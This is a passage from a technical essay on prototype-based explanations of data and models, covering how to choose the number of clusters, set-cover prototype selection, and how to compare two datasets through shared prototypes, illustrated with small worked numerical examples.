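| 1 | 1,406 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 156 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.89 | 99 | 700 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.65 at best | 0 | 519 |

The silhouette is highest at k = 3, but the elbow is ambiguous even in this simple example. On an ordinary plot the sharpest bend is at k = 2, because the first drop is 1,250 and the next only 150. At that scale, the difference between 156 at k = 2 and 6 at k = 3 is hard to see. If the plot starts at k = 2 instead, the bend at k = 3 becomes obvious. The elbow method therefore gives two prototypes if we look for the sharpest angle, and three if we look for the point where further improvement becomes negligible.

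The elbow and the silhouette also have no way of reporting that the data contain no groups. The gap statistic deals with this by clustering random datasets, usually with points spread evenly over the same range as the real data. It then computes

gap(k) = average log squared error on the random datasets − log squared error on the real data.

A large gap means that k clusters fit the real data much better than they would fit data without groups. Starting from k = 1, the original rule picks the first k whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1 minus that gap's standard error. Subtracting the standard error allows for variation between the random datasets.

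A rough version of the method for the nine numbers replaces the random datasets with the rule that evenly spread data on a line have a squared error proportional to 1/k². If the gap is set to 0 at k = 1, it is 0.81 at k = 2, 3.26 at k = 3 and 2.97 at k = 4, so the answer is again three clusters. The full method would give a less certain answer, because random sets of only nine points vary a lot.

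### Criticism of the elbow, and some replies

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, argues that researchers and teachers should abandon the elbow method. The two axes measure different things, so the angle between parts of the curve depends on the scale of the plot and has no meaning. The curve also falls and flattens for data without groups, as Zador's theorem predicts. Robert Thorndike, whose 1953 article is the usual source for the method, had already written that the curves gave little support for choosing k this way.

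Schubert tested eight automatic versions of the elbow method on artificial datasets. All of them found three well-separated groups. On data with 25 groups, some of them touching, their answers ranged from 3 to 38, and none was 25. Some answers also depended on the largest k plotted. One method, AutoElbow, found three overlapping groups when the largest k was 10, but reported six for the same data when the largest k was 25.

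Among the alternatives that he recommends is the variance ratio criterion, from 1974. With n points it is

variance ratio = [(squared error at 1 − squared error at k) / (k − 1)] / [squared error at k / (n − k)].

The numerator measures how much error the clusters remove per extra centre, and the denominator measures how much remains. In Schubert's test this criterion found all 25 groups. But it cannot return k = 1, so for evenly spread data it suggested 9 or 20 groups, depending on the range. Schubert notes that anyone who looked at the scores would still see that these results are poor.

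The evidence on the gap statistic is mixed. Schubert also recommends it, although in his test it failed to identify evenly spread data as having no groups. In *The elbow statistic*, Pérez-Reche (2026) found that the original rule for choosing k correctly returned k = 1 for 99 of 100 evenly spread two-dimensional datasets, while a common variant that picks the k with the largest gap did so for only 11. The result therefore depends heavily on the rule used, which may explain part of the disagreement.

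Pérez-Reche's answer to the criticism is to keep the elbow but test whether it could have arisen by chance. The test uses the ratio of successive improvements:

elbow statistic at k = (improvement from k − 1 to k) / (improvement from k to k + 1) − 1.

Multiplying all the distances by a constant doesn't change the ratio. For the nine numbers, it is 99 at k = 3 and 7.3 at k = 2, which resolves the ambiguity in the plot. Schubert tested the same formula as one of eight elbow methods, and it gave k = 38. Pérez-Reche adds a comparison with random datasets, as in the gap statistic, and reports every k at which the ratio is significantly larger for the real data.

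One of Pérez-Reche's examples has 200 points in three groups, two of which partly overlap. The silhouette gave two clusters, the variance ratio nine and the original gap rule one. The new test gave both two and three, which is reasonable for data that look like two groups from a distance and three from close up. But when he corrected for having tested many values of k, nothing remained significant. In 100 evenly spread datasets, the test found structure in 22 without the correction and in 3 with it. Users therefore have to weigh the risk of missing real groups against the risk of accepting false ones.

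Another reply applies only to ultrametrics, in which the distance between two points is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third point. The time since two species' last common ancestor is one such distance. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) calls the elbow method "surprisingly viable" in this setting. One computation gives the best clustering for every k, so approximation errors cannot create a false bend. Each additional cluster also improves the fit by no more than the one before. But someone still has to decide when an improvement is too small to justify another cluster.

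### When the statistical answer does not suit the reader

All these methods look for the number of groups in the data, which may differ from the number of prototypes a reader needs. Suppose a bank's customers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80. There are no separate groups, so the correct statistical answer is k = 1. The best single prototype is aged 50, which is 30 years from the youngest and oldest customers. Five prototypes aged 26, 38, 50, 62 and 74 would describe the customers much better, because nobody would be more than 6 years from the nearest one, even though the boundaries between their cells are arbitrary.

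A statistically good k can also be too small for the question being asked. In a dataset of 569 breast tissue samples, most of Pérez-Reche's tests supported two or three clusters, roughly matching the division into benign and malignant. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know what a typical sample of each kind looks like. But someone who wants to know which benign samples a model might mistake for malignant ones needs prototypes near the boundary, where there may be no separate cluster.

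In other cases, the statistical method chooses more prototypes than a reader needs. Schubert's dataset with 25 groups has a second good solution at k = 8, where the improvement over evenly spread data is greatest. Going from 24 to 25 centres only separates three touching groups that previously shared two centres. Schubert considers both solutions useful, and a reader who wants an overview could reasonably prefer eight prototypes to 25. More data can make this problem worse, because random variation in the elbow statistic shrinks as a dataset grows. Smaller differences between groups then become significant, although readers have no more time to read about them.

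Some criteria for choosing k penalize each additional centre. Those based on description length treat clustering as data compression. More centres mean smaller deviations to store, but the centres also take up space, and the best k gives the shortest total description. This has the same form as the tradeoff between faithfulness and interpretability, except that it counts storage instead of reading effort. The two can differ, since a photograph takes far more storage than a row of 50 numbers but is usually much quicker to understand.

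Reporting the error in familiar units may help someone who knows the subject judge whether it is small enough. Schubert suggests the square root of the squared error divided by n − k, which is roughly a standard deviation around the nearest centre. For the nine numbers, it is 13.3 at k = 1, 4.7 at k = 2 and 1.0 at k = 3. If the numbers are ages, an error of about five years may be acceptable in a marketing report but not in a study of child development.

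Babbar and colleagues give more informal advice. For tables, they suggest drawing a two-dimensional map of the data and estimating the number of groups by eye. For images and sound, they recommend starting with too many prototypes and reducing the number while checking the map and looking for duplicates. This advice takes the reader's needs into account, but two people following it could easily choose different numbers.

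### Whether prototypes generalise cluster centres

Babbar and colleagues regard prototypes as a generalisation of cluster centres, with more freedom in where to place them. Clustering already allows some of that freedom.

Restricting prototypes to real cases, for instance, is what k-medoids does. Prioritising a region is also possible by giving each point a weight w(x) and minimising

weighted error = the sum, over all points x, of w(x) × the distance from x to its nearest prototype.

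Suppose a reader cares mainly about the six lowest of the nine numbers, so each of those gets a weight of 5. With k = 2, the unweighted solution of 3 and 32 now has an error of 152, and the best pair is 2 and 12, with an error of 80. The mean distance for the lower six drops from 5 to 0.67, but for the upper three it rises from 0.67 to 20. Giving a number a weight of 5 is equivalent to including it five times, so an ordinary k-medoids program can find the answer. The same is true of k-means with squared distances.

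Leaving out the weights also treats regions unequally. Boutoille and Pagès note that the distribution of a large set of optimal centres is closely related to that of the data. For k-means on a line, a region where the data are eight times as dense gets about twice as many centres per unit of length. Dense regions therefore get more prototypes, but fewer per data point. Anyone who wants a different allocation has to specify it.

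However, any list of real cases is optimal under some weighting, because giving all the weight to the listed cases and none to the others reduces the error to zero. A weighted objective is therefore informative only if the weights are justified independently of the list, for example by how much harm a wrong decision would do in each region.

Choosing prototypes by hand departs further from clustering. For census data, Babbar and colleagues combined low, middle and high ages with low, middle and high levels of education to make nine prototypes. This grid is not chosen to minimise any error over the data, and some of its cells could be almost empty. But the reader knows in advance what each prototype represents and can compare, say, older people with little education and older people with a lot. The mean distance still measures how well these prototypes fit the data, and comparing it with the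 mean distance for k-means or k-medoids at the same k shows how much fit is lost by choosing them by hand.

Prototype methods can also let a prototype represent the points within a given radius instead of the points nearest to it, leave some points unrepresented, or use labels and a model's predictions. Standard k-means does none of these. The comparison with k-means therefore explains the tradeoff well when each point belongs to its nearest prototype and closeness is the only goal, but it is incomplete for other kinds of explanation.

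### Selecting 128 rows from a table

Careful placement may matter less when there are many prototypes. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (Abdullah, 2026) compared three ways of selecting 128 rows from each of 15 datasets as examples for TabPFN, a neural network that reads rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. Abdullah selected the examples at random, by farthest-point selection, or by running k-means and taking the real row nearest to each centre. He repeated each selection three times and measured how well the predictions separated the classes in the remaining data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

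No method was consistently better. K-means did better than random selection on eight datasets, worse on six and the same on one, with an average advantage of only 0.002. The largest difference between any two methods was 0.043, on a dataset of credit applications where the results also varied widely between repetitions. Random selection took about 0.0003 seconds, compared with 0.04 for farthest-point selection and 0.22 for k-means.

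Quantisation theory gives one possible reason. Perera and colleagues show that, as k grows, the mean squared distance to the nearest of k random points shrinks at the same rate as with the best k points, but with a larger constant factor. For evenly spread data and a large k, the mean squared distance with random points is six times the lowest possible in one dimension and about twice the lowest possible in two. In ten dimensions it is at most about 10 per cent above the lowest possible, so a better method could reduce it only slightly.

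With few prototypes and distinct groups, random selection is much less reliable. Three numbers drawn at random from the nine include one from each group only 32 per cent of the time. Abdullah's results also suggest that selection matters more for short lists. With 20 random sets of 16 rows from a diabetes dataset, the scores ranged from 0.503 to 0.839. With 128 rows, the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 per cent of their mean. On the smallest dataset, 128 rows made up more than three quarters of the training data, so the three methods must have chosen many of the same rows.

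In another experiment, Abdullah chose 128 rows whose averages were as close as possible to those of the whole dataset. The score on the diabetes data was 0.488, compared with 0.859 for random rows, and it was also lower on most of the other datasets. The selected rows tended to lie close together near the middle of the data and left out much of its variety, so a set of prototypes can match a dataset's averages and still describe it poorly.

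The study measured prediction, not explanation, and nobody had to read the 128 rows. The difference is clearest in a test where Abdullah replaced up to 70 per cent of the rows with copies of others. TabPFN's score changed by no more than about 0.015 on 13 of the 15 datasets, but a person reading the same list would spend most of their time on rows they had already seen.

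## Fixing the neighbourhood size first: prototype selection as a covering problem

Clustering methods start from the number of prototypes and put no limit on how far a case can be from its prototype. The covering approach instead fixes a radius ε and looks for the fewest prototypes that put every case within ε of at least one of them. This suits a reader who can say how much two cases can differ before one is no longer a fair example of the other. A doctor might accept a 62-year-old as an example of patients aged 57 to 67 without knowing how many prototypes there should be.

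Computer scientists call this the set cover problem. The task is to find the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every point. Here, the collection consists of one ball around each data point. The table gives the answers for the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33.

| Radius ε | Fewest prototypes | A best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | all nine points |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2, 12 and 32 |
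| 10.5 | 2 | 3 and 32 |
| 20.5 | 1 | 13 |

Covering the data takes three prototypes at any radius between 1 and 10, so someone who picks a radius in this wide range finds the three groups without knowing their number in advance. No radius needs between four and eight prototypes, so the covering method cannot produce the arbitrary split that k-medoids makes at k = 4.

Covering has its own weakness, because it ignores where a point lies within a ball. At ε = 5, the prototypes 1, 11 and 31 cover the data as well as 2, 12 and 32, and so do 25 other sets of three. Picking the set with the lowest mean distance would break the tie in favour of the middle of each group, but this is an extra step.

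### Penalties for missing and wrong coverage

Plain set cover also ignores labels, so a ball around an approved applicant may contain rejected ones. Bien and Tibshirani therefore choose separate prototypes for each class. A class's balls should cover as many of its own points as possible and as few points of other classes as possible. These aims can conflict, so they use a "prize-collecting" version of set cover, which allows a point to stay uncovered at a price. They minimise

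total cost = U + W + λ × P.

- U is the number of points with no prototype of their own class within ε.
- W is the number of wrong coverings. A point counts once for every prototype of another class within ε of it.
- P is the number of prototypes, and λ is the price of each one.

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, because each point either is a prototype or is not. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of points. Even a list of all n points would then add only 1 to the objective, as much as a single uncovered point. The third term therefore only breaks ties between lists that do equally well on the first two.

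Suppose a model approves every applicant in the nine-number example except 13, and ε is 1.5. With λ = 1/9, three possible lists compare as follows.

| Prototypes | Uncovered | Wrongly covered | λ × number of prototypes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 12 and 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 2, 11 and 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2, 11, 13 and 32 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.44 |

Moving the middle prototype from 12 to 11 keeps the rejected applicant out of its ball. Adding 13 as an example of a rejection would cover that applicant but would also wrongly cover 12. These two effects cancel, and each extra prototype carries its own penalty, so the best list contains no rejections.

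When Bien and Tibshirani applied the method to 1,708 proteins, 45 of them from one family, it also left some groups of proteins without a prototype, because every candidate in them had too many proteins of the other class within ε. This keeps the prototypes typical of their class but removes examples from the regions where classes mix. Showing the uncovered points as criticisms would restore those examples.

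### The greedy algorithm

Finding the optimal list is NP-hard. Candidates can't be scored separately, because balls overlap and the value of adding one depends on which points the others already cover. The 7,291 postal digits have more than 10^2,194 subsets, too many to check one by one.

Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm for general set cover can guarantee a cover much smaller than ln n times the minimum, where n is the number of points to cover. For 7,291 points, that is about nine times the minimum. Set cover is easier when the sets are balls in ordinary space, but Bien and Tibshirani also allow measures of difference that do not obey the usual rules of geometry.

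Their preferred method is a greedy algorithm, which makes the best single addition at each step. It scores each candidate by

gain = points of its class newly covered − points of other classes in its ball − λ.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Calculate the gain of every candidate.
3. Add the candidate with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidate has a positive gain.

In the example with the rejected applicant, the algorithm first picks 2 and 32, which have gains of 2.89 each. It then picks 11, which has a gain of 1.89, compared with 0.89 for 12. Adding 13 would give a gain of −0.11, so the algorithm stops. In this case, the list it has found is optimal.

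The greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest set of prototypes. For example, suppose a class has seven points at 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12, and ε = 3.5. The prototypes 4 and 10 cover all seven. The greedy algorithm picks 7 first, because its ball contains five points and no other ball contains more than four. This leaves 2 and 12 uncovered, and they are too far apart to share a prototype, so the algorithm selects three prototypes instead of two.

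If the number of prototypes is fixed and labels are ignored, greedy selection has a better guarantee. It covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) as many points as the best list of that length. In the seven-point example, its first two prototypes cover six of the seven points.

Bien and Tibshirani also tried solving an easier problem in which a point can be a fraction of a prototype, then rounding the fractions at random to 0 or 1. This was slower and needed more memory than the greedy algorithm, which they prefer partly because it puts the prototypes in order. For a given radius, a reader who wants more detail can continue down the list and keep every prototype already seen, whereas the best k-medoids set can lose prototypes when k increases.

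Exact solutions have become more practical since then. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers for integer programs are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, because of better algorithms and hardware. If the full dataset is still too large to solve exactly, an exact solution on a smaller sample can show how far the greedy algorithm falls short of the optimum.

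### Results on handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani selected prototypes from the 7,291 postal digits at a range of radii, then classified 2,007 other images by giving each the digit of its nearest prototype. They measured the difference between images by tangent distance, which ignores small changes in features such as the thickness and slant of a stroke. The lowest error was 2.49 per cent, with 3,372 prototypes. Using every training image as a prototype gave an error of 3.09 per cent.

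This is 50 misclassified images instead of 62. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because they chose the radius that did best on the test images, which they acknowledge makes the figure too favourable. An earlier study reported an error of 2.6 per cent for the full training set, perhaps because it calculated tangent distance differently. It is safer to conclude that fewer than half the training images classified new images about as well as the full set did.

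The earlier version of the work, Bien and Tibshirani (2009), in *Classification by Set Cover*, gives the number of prototypes for all ten digits.

| Digit | Training images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
| 3 | 658 | 551 | 84% |
| 4 | 652 | 324 | 50% |
| 5 | 556 | 486 | 87% |
| 6 | 664 | 217 | 33% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |
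| 8 | 542 | 378 | 70% |
| 9 | 644 | 154 | 24% |

Seven prototypes are enough for the digit 1 because people write it in much the same way. The average distance between two 1s is less than half that for any other digit. The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 of the 1,005 images of 1s, along with four images of other digits that look very much like 1s. Readers can see which digits vary most from the number of prototypes per digit. They can't learn this from K-medoids run on each class separately, because the user chooses how many prototypes each class gets.

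But a list that contains 90 per cent of all the 2s hardly summarises them. Each of the 2,914 prototypes added after the first 458 covered only itself, so the first 458 had left at least 2,914 of the 7,291 training images (about 40 per cent) uncovered. The algorithm kept going because the penalty for adding a prototype is small. If an uncovered image has no image of a different digit within ε, making it a prototype removes one uncovered point and adds a penalty of only 1/7,291.

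A higher λ stops the algorithm sooner without changing the order of the list. Any value slightly above 1 would stop it after 458 prototypes, and λ = 6 stops it after 88. With those 88, the nearest-prototype rule misclassified 276 test images that it had classified correctly with the full list. It made 50 mistakes with the full list, so its error with the short one must be between about 14 and 16 per cent. That is poor for sorting mail, but 88 small images fit on one page and may still give a good idea of how people write digits.

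Bien and Tibshirani's visual comparison, mentioned earlier, set 100 k-means centroids, ten for each digit, against about 100 prototypes obtained with a larger radius. The prototypes looked sharper and more varied, but the two sets differed in two ways. Each prototype was a single original image rather than an average, and the covering method could also choose more prototypes for the digits that vary most, while k-means produced ten centroids for every digit, even the digit 1. Using the real image nearest to each centroid would have separated these effects. The comparison was also by eye, with no test of what readers learned from either set.

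### Tuning the radius for accuracy

Bien and Tibshirani suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means selecting prototypes from part of the data and checking how well they predict the labels of the rest. They did this on six small public datasets, using two distance measures and a rule that favours a simpler choice when its error is almost as low. The resulting lists ranged from 3 prototypes to an entire training set.

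On a heart disease dataset, using four of the 180 patients as prototypes gave an error of 13.3 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent using all 180. A short explanation can therefore also predict well. But cross-validation kept all 352 examples in a dataset of spoken vowels with 11 classes, and 933 of the 1,708 proteins.

The best radius for prediction depends on how closely the classes are mixed. If examples of different classes lie near each other, only small balls can separate them, and covering the data with small balls takes a long list of prototypes. The calculation doesn't account for the reader's time or patience. Older methods, designed purely for efficient classification, can be even less suitable as summaries. Bien and Tibshirani note that these older methods tend to keep examples on the boundary between classes, while theirs keeps examples from regions where one class dominates.

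Someone who needs a shorter list can raise either λ or ε, but the resulting lists differ. If we add the isolated value 50 to the nine numbers and ignore labels, ε = 1.5 gives the four prototypes 2, 12, 32 and 50. Raising λ to 2 removes 50 because it covers only itself. The remaining prototypes still fit their groups closely, but the list omits an unusual case. Raising ε to 10.5 instead also gives three prototypes, such as 3, 32 and 50. This keeps the unusual case but leaves the two low groups sharing one prototype. Cross-validation cannot settle which list is better, because that depends on whether the reader cares more about common cases or exceptions.

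### One radius or many

The digit results also depend on giving every ball the same radius. In a related method, class cover catch digraphs, each ball has its own radius, extending from its central point to the nearest point of another class. The balls define a digraph, or network of arrows, with an arrow from one point to another if the ball around the first contains the second. A greedy algorithm then picks balls until they cover the whole class.

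Suppose a model approves the six lower numbers, 1 to 13, and rejects 31, 32 and 33. A ball around any approved number can grow until it covers all six, so one prototype is enough for each class. These prototypes summarise the decisions accurately but no longer show that the approved applicants form two groups. Bien and Tibshirani chose a fixed radius for this reason. A region containing only one class may still have variety that the prototypes should show, such as sevens with and without a serif.

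The argument for variable radii is that the right level of detail varies across the input space. A radius small enough to separate two similar digits may be too small for digits that people write in many ways, as the 661 prototypes for the digit 2 suggest. As noted earlier, the distance within which a model's decision is guaranteed not to change also differs between prototypes. Ending each ball at the nearest point of another class adapts its radius to these differences, to the extent that the available data show where the decision changes.

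Variable radii can also be informative. Manukyan and Ceyhan (2019), in *Classification of Imbalanced Data with a Geometric Digraph Family*, argue that the radii preserve some of the information in the omitted points about how the data are distributed around each prototype. Listing each prototype with its radius would show readers how far they could generalise from that prototype.

In simulations and on real data, Manukyan and Ceyhan found that these methods classified well even when one class greatly outnumbered the other. However, because a ball may not contain any point of another class, one mislabelled case in the middle of a group shrinks every ball near it. They also tested a relaxed version that allows some points to be wrongly covered and others to be left uncovered. It performed better than the strict version and kept far fewer points. These results concern classification, so they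 do not settle Bien and Tibshirani's objection, which is about what a reader would miss.

A compromise is to give every neighbourhood the same number of points. Bien and Tibshirani describe doing this by replacing distances with ranks, so that the nearest point to a prototype is at distance 1, the next at distance 2, and so on. Balls are then small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. However, common cases take up more of the list, even when they are all alike. If each ball held 50 images, covering the 1,005 examples of the digit 1 would take at least 21 prototypes, most of them nearly identical, whereas a fixed radius needed seven.

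*GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction of the comparison. It explains graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network, such as the accounts in a set of financial transactions. Item A represents item B if A is among B's k nearest neighbours with the same predicted class. Here k is the number of neighbours, not of prototypes. Distances come from the model's internal representation. The user sets the number of prototypes, and a greedy algorithm selects items that together represent as many others as possible.

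The isolated value 50 needs its own prototype both with a fixed radius of 1.5 and when each ball holds three points. Under the reversed rule with two neighbours, either 33 or 32 can represent it because they are its nearest values, although 33 is 17 away. No other number has 50 among its two nearest, so 50 can't represent any of them. The list of prototypes stays short and leaves out isolated values, but a reader could take 33 as a good example of 50, which it hardly resembles.

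The reversed rule requires choosing a number of neighbours instead of a radius. It also helps with large datasets, because Armgaan and colleagues can estimate how many items each candidate represents from a random sample. According to their formula, about 3,000 sampled items are enough to estimate the share of items a candidate represents to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however large the dataset is.

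### Choosing two quantities and calculating the third

The number of prototypes, the radius and the coverage depend on one another, so a user can set any two and calculate the third. Plain set cover fixes the radius, requires full coverage and finds the smallest number of prototypes that achieves it. Armgaan and colleagues fix the number of prototypes and the rule that defines neighbourhoods, and maximise coverage.

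A prototype can also cover points that it should not. In *Interpreting clusters via prototype optimization*, Carrizosa Priego, Kurishchenko and colleagues (2021) take clusters found by another method and explain each one as the cases close to a prototype. They maximise the number of true positives, which are members of the cluster that fit this description, and minimise the number of false positives, which are members of other clusters that also fit it. According to Lawless, Kalagnanam and colleagues, in *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope Machines*, this model selects the radius along with the prototype.

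Bien and Tibshirani add the two kinds of error together, so one uncovered point counts as much as one wrong covering. Carrizosa Priego and colleagues keep them separate. Suppose a small radius captures 90 of a cluster's 100 members and 5 outsiders, while a larger one captures 98 members and 30 outsiders. Neither radius is better on both counts, and the user can decide which error matters more. Their model also controls both error rates within each cluster. Without this control, an explanation could miss every member of a cluster of ten in a dataset of 1,000 and lose only 1 per cent of the possible true positives.

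Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, fix the number of prototypes and the coverage, and calculate the smallest radius that makes both possible. Coverage can change only when the radius reaches a distance that actually occurs between two points, so they need to test only those distances. For each one they run the greedy algorithm, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the greedy list reaches the target, the radius is large enough.
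- If the greedy list covers so little that even a list covering 1/0.63 times as much would miss the target, the radius is too small.
- Otherwise, an exact solver decides.

Two prototypes cannot cover all nine numbers at a radius of 0. The greedy list covers two points, so no pair can cover more than three. At a radius of 9, the greedy list covers eight points, which does not rule out a pair that covers all nine, but an exact search finds none. At 10, the greedy list covers all nine, so 10 is the smallest radius that works.

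Lowering the coverage target can reduce the radius sharply. Two prototypes need a radius of 9 to cover eight of the nine numbers and 8 to cover seven, but only 1 to cover six, because the list can then leave out a whole group. The reader then needs to know both the coverage and that the missing points are similar cases, not scattered exceptions.

A coverage target also avoids some of the problems with units. Doubling or squaring every distance changes the calculated radius but not the choice of prototypes, because the order of the distances stays the same. The user still has to decide how to weigh one feature against another, because the weights affect that order.

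Moon and colleagues developed the procedure to select personas rather than to explain data. Personas are short descriptions of people that a language model uses to vary its answers. The results still show how much the selection rule can matter for a short list. At the calibrated radius, five personas chosen for coverage represented 90 per cent of the collection, compared with 59 per cent for five random ones. Five chosen to be as far apart as possible represented only 0.5 per cent, because personas that differ most from one another tend to have few others near them.

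## Explaining how two datasets differ

A set of prototypes can also show how two datasets differ. A hospital that adopts another hospital's model may want to know which kinds of patient are rarer in its own records. A company that generates artificial data may want to know which real cases its generator rarely produces. Statistical tests can detect a difference between datasets, and formulas can measure its size, but neither shows a person what the difference is. Babbar and colleagues designed their method to explain such differences. In such comparisons, too few prototypes can hide a real difference, and too many can suggest one that does not exist.

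### Two differences for each prototype

The method takes its prototypes from one dataset, A, and then assigns every point in A and in a second dataset, B, to its nearest prototype. Both datasets therefore share the same cells. For each prototype, the explanation reports two numbers:

difference in share = percentage of A's points in the cell − percentage of B's points in the cell

difference in distance = mean distance to the prototype for A's points in the cell − the same mean for B's points.

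Babbar and colleagues call these the neighbouring sample proportion difference and the neighbouring sample distance difference. The first is large when one dataset has more cases near the prototype, and the second is large when one dataset's cases resemble the prototype less than the other's.

The method was tested on artificial data with a known difference. Dataset A had six clusters of 60 points each, with centres on a circle of radius 10, and B had matching clusters on a circle of radius 20. With A's cluster centres as prototypes, the shares were equal in every cell but B's points were much farther away, which correctly suggests that every cluster had moved. When B's clusters also had unequal sizes, the shares changed to match. An earlier method by Kulinski and Inouye, which pairs each point in A with one in B, gave an unintelligible result in the second case because no such pairing fits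 clusters of different sizes. The test was easy, though, because the clusters were distinct and the number of prototypes was already correct.

Both numbers can be zero even when the datasets differ. Suppose a prototype is 40 years old, half the people in A are 35 and half are 45, and everyone in B is 45. Every person is five years from the prototype, so both numbers are zero even though B has no 35-year-olds.

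Taking the prototypes from A also affects the comparison. Suppose half the people in A are 30 and half are 50, and the prototypes are these two ages. In B, 40 per cent are 30, 40 per cent are 50 and 20 per cent are 90. The 90-year-olds join the 50-year-old's cell, which then holds 60 per cent of B and 50 per cent of A. Judging by these figures, a reader would think B has a larger share of people like the 50-year-old, but it has a smaller one. The reader can detect the problem from the distances, because B's points in that cell are about 13 years from the prototype on average and A's are at zero.

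Taking prototypes from B as well would reveal the missing group. *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* avoids the problem by learning prototypes from all the datasets together. It then separates the prototypes that several datasets share from those that occur mainly in one.

### Census records, credit reports and heart signals

The simplest real example uses the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. Babbar and colleagues compared men with women on age, years of education and whether they earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. Their nine hand-built prototypes combine the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of men's age and education. A small decision tree trained on the men's data predicted whether each prototype had a high income.

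The average distances were similar for men and women, but the shares differed considerably. A much larger share of men than women was in the cell of a prototype aged about 40 with 13 years of education, equivalent to a bachelor's degree, and a high income. Babbar and colleagues conclude that the female dataset contains fewer middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree and a high income.

That conclusion is plausible, since 291 of the 1,000 men they tabulate had a high income, compared with 101 of the 1,000 women. However, it describes the prototype more exactly than the cell. They measured age and education in standard deviations (about 13 years and 2.5 years, their figures imply) and left income as 0 or 1. A 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree and a low income is about 1 unit from this prototype. The other eight prototypes are all farther from that person, because each differs by at least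 three years of education or about 15 years of age. The high earner's cell therefore includes some low earners, and the difference in share combines them with the high earners.

The second example uses HELOC, a collection of credit reports on about 12,000 people. Babbar and colleagues split it by a risk score from outside agencies, with scores of 70 or less in A and scores above 70 in B. Naming the groups by score is clearest because the paper uses the labels "low risk" and "high risk" inconsistently. Of the 5,312 people with scores of 70 or less, 3,566 defaulted on a loan, compared with 1,169 of the 4,559 people with scores above 70.

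The paper lists four prototypes, which were k-means centres from the group with scores of 70 or less. That group had a smaller share of people near Prototype 3 than the higher-scoring group, but their average distance from it was similar. The paper describes Prototype 3 as having one account in good standing, one that had been more than 60 days overdue, no instalment loans, and an oldest account opened seven months ago.

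This profile is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Credit histories averaged 67 months in the group with scores of 70 or less and 87 months in the group with higher scores, so someone with a seven-month history would be unusual in either. It is also surprising that people with a recent overdue account are more common among those with higher scores. The prototype is a k-means centre, so it may not match any real applicant. A reader would have to look at the people in the cell before relying on this description.

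In a third example, Babbar and colleagues compared 16,058 pulse recordings from smartwatches with 3,000 artificial ones, using prototypes a neural network had learned from the real recordings. The average distances were again similar, but the artificial data had too few signals like Prototypes 1 and 4 and too many like Prototype 2. Babbar and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator add the kinds of noise visible in Prototypes 1 and 4.

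Some of this difference could come from how the data were prepared. Every recording was converted to 2,400 time steps, but the real recordings lasted 25 seconds and the artificial ones 30. The same heartbeat therefore takes up fewer steps in an artificial recording and looks faster. The comparison cannot separate this effect from a fault in the generator.

### How large cells hide differences

When two groups are represented by the same prototype, differences in their proportions between datasets cancel out. For example, dataset A might have 50 people aged 30 and 50 aged 70, while dataset B has 20 aged 30 and 80 aged 70.

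| Prototypes | Cell | Share of A | Share of B | Difference in share | Mean distance in A | Mean distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (average of A) | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 70 (a real person) | 70 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 30 and 70 | 30 | 50% | 20% | +30 points | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 70 | 70 | 50% | 80% | −30 points | 0 | 0 |

With a single prototype, every point belongs to the same cell, so the shares cannot differ. A prototype at 50 is equally far from both groups, so the average distance doesn't distinguish the two datasets either. With a prototype at 70, B's members are closer on average, but this could also mean that everyone in B is slightly older. Only the pair of prototypes shows that the younger group is smaller in B.

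The same cancellation happens whenever two cells merge, because their differences in share are added together. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the percentage of one dataset that would have to change cells for the shares to match. This mismatch is 30 per cent with two prototypes and zero with one, and splitting a cell can never reduce it.

*MAUVE* (2021) compares human and machine-written text by counting how many passages of each fall into k-means clusters, and reports that too few clusters make the two collections seem closer than they are. With only four prototypes for HELOC, the average cell contains more than 1,300 people from the group with scores of 70 or less, so quite large subgroups could grow and shrink without changing the result.

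In an appendix, Babbar and colleagues illustrate the benefit of more prototypes by plotting the average distance from points to their prototype against the number of prototypes. They mention both the Adult and HELOC datasets in the text, but the plot covers only Adult. They give no values from the plot in the text and do not use it to recommend how many prototypes to use.

The plot also doesn't show whether the extra prototypes improve the comparison. The same appendix defines a faithful explanation as one that captures the actual difference between two datasets, but average distance measures how well the prototypes fit the points. For example, if A and B have the same proportions of young and old people and differ only in income, a prototype for each age group may greatly reduce the average distance without revealing anything about income.

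### How small cells suggest false differences

More prototypes also mean fewer points in each cell, so chance has a greater effect on the shares. If a cell truly contains a proportion p of the population, the share in a random sample of n points has

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 50 equally common cells and 100 points in each dataset, each cell's expected share p is 0.02, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference in a cell's share between the two datasets is about 2 points, as large as the share itself. Even if both datasets come from the same population, the shares will differ by at least 2 points in about 22 of the 50 cells.

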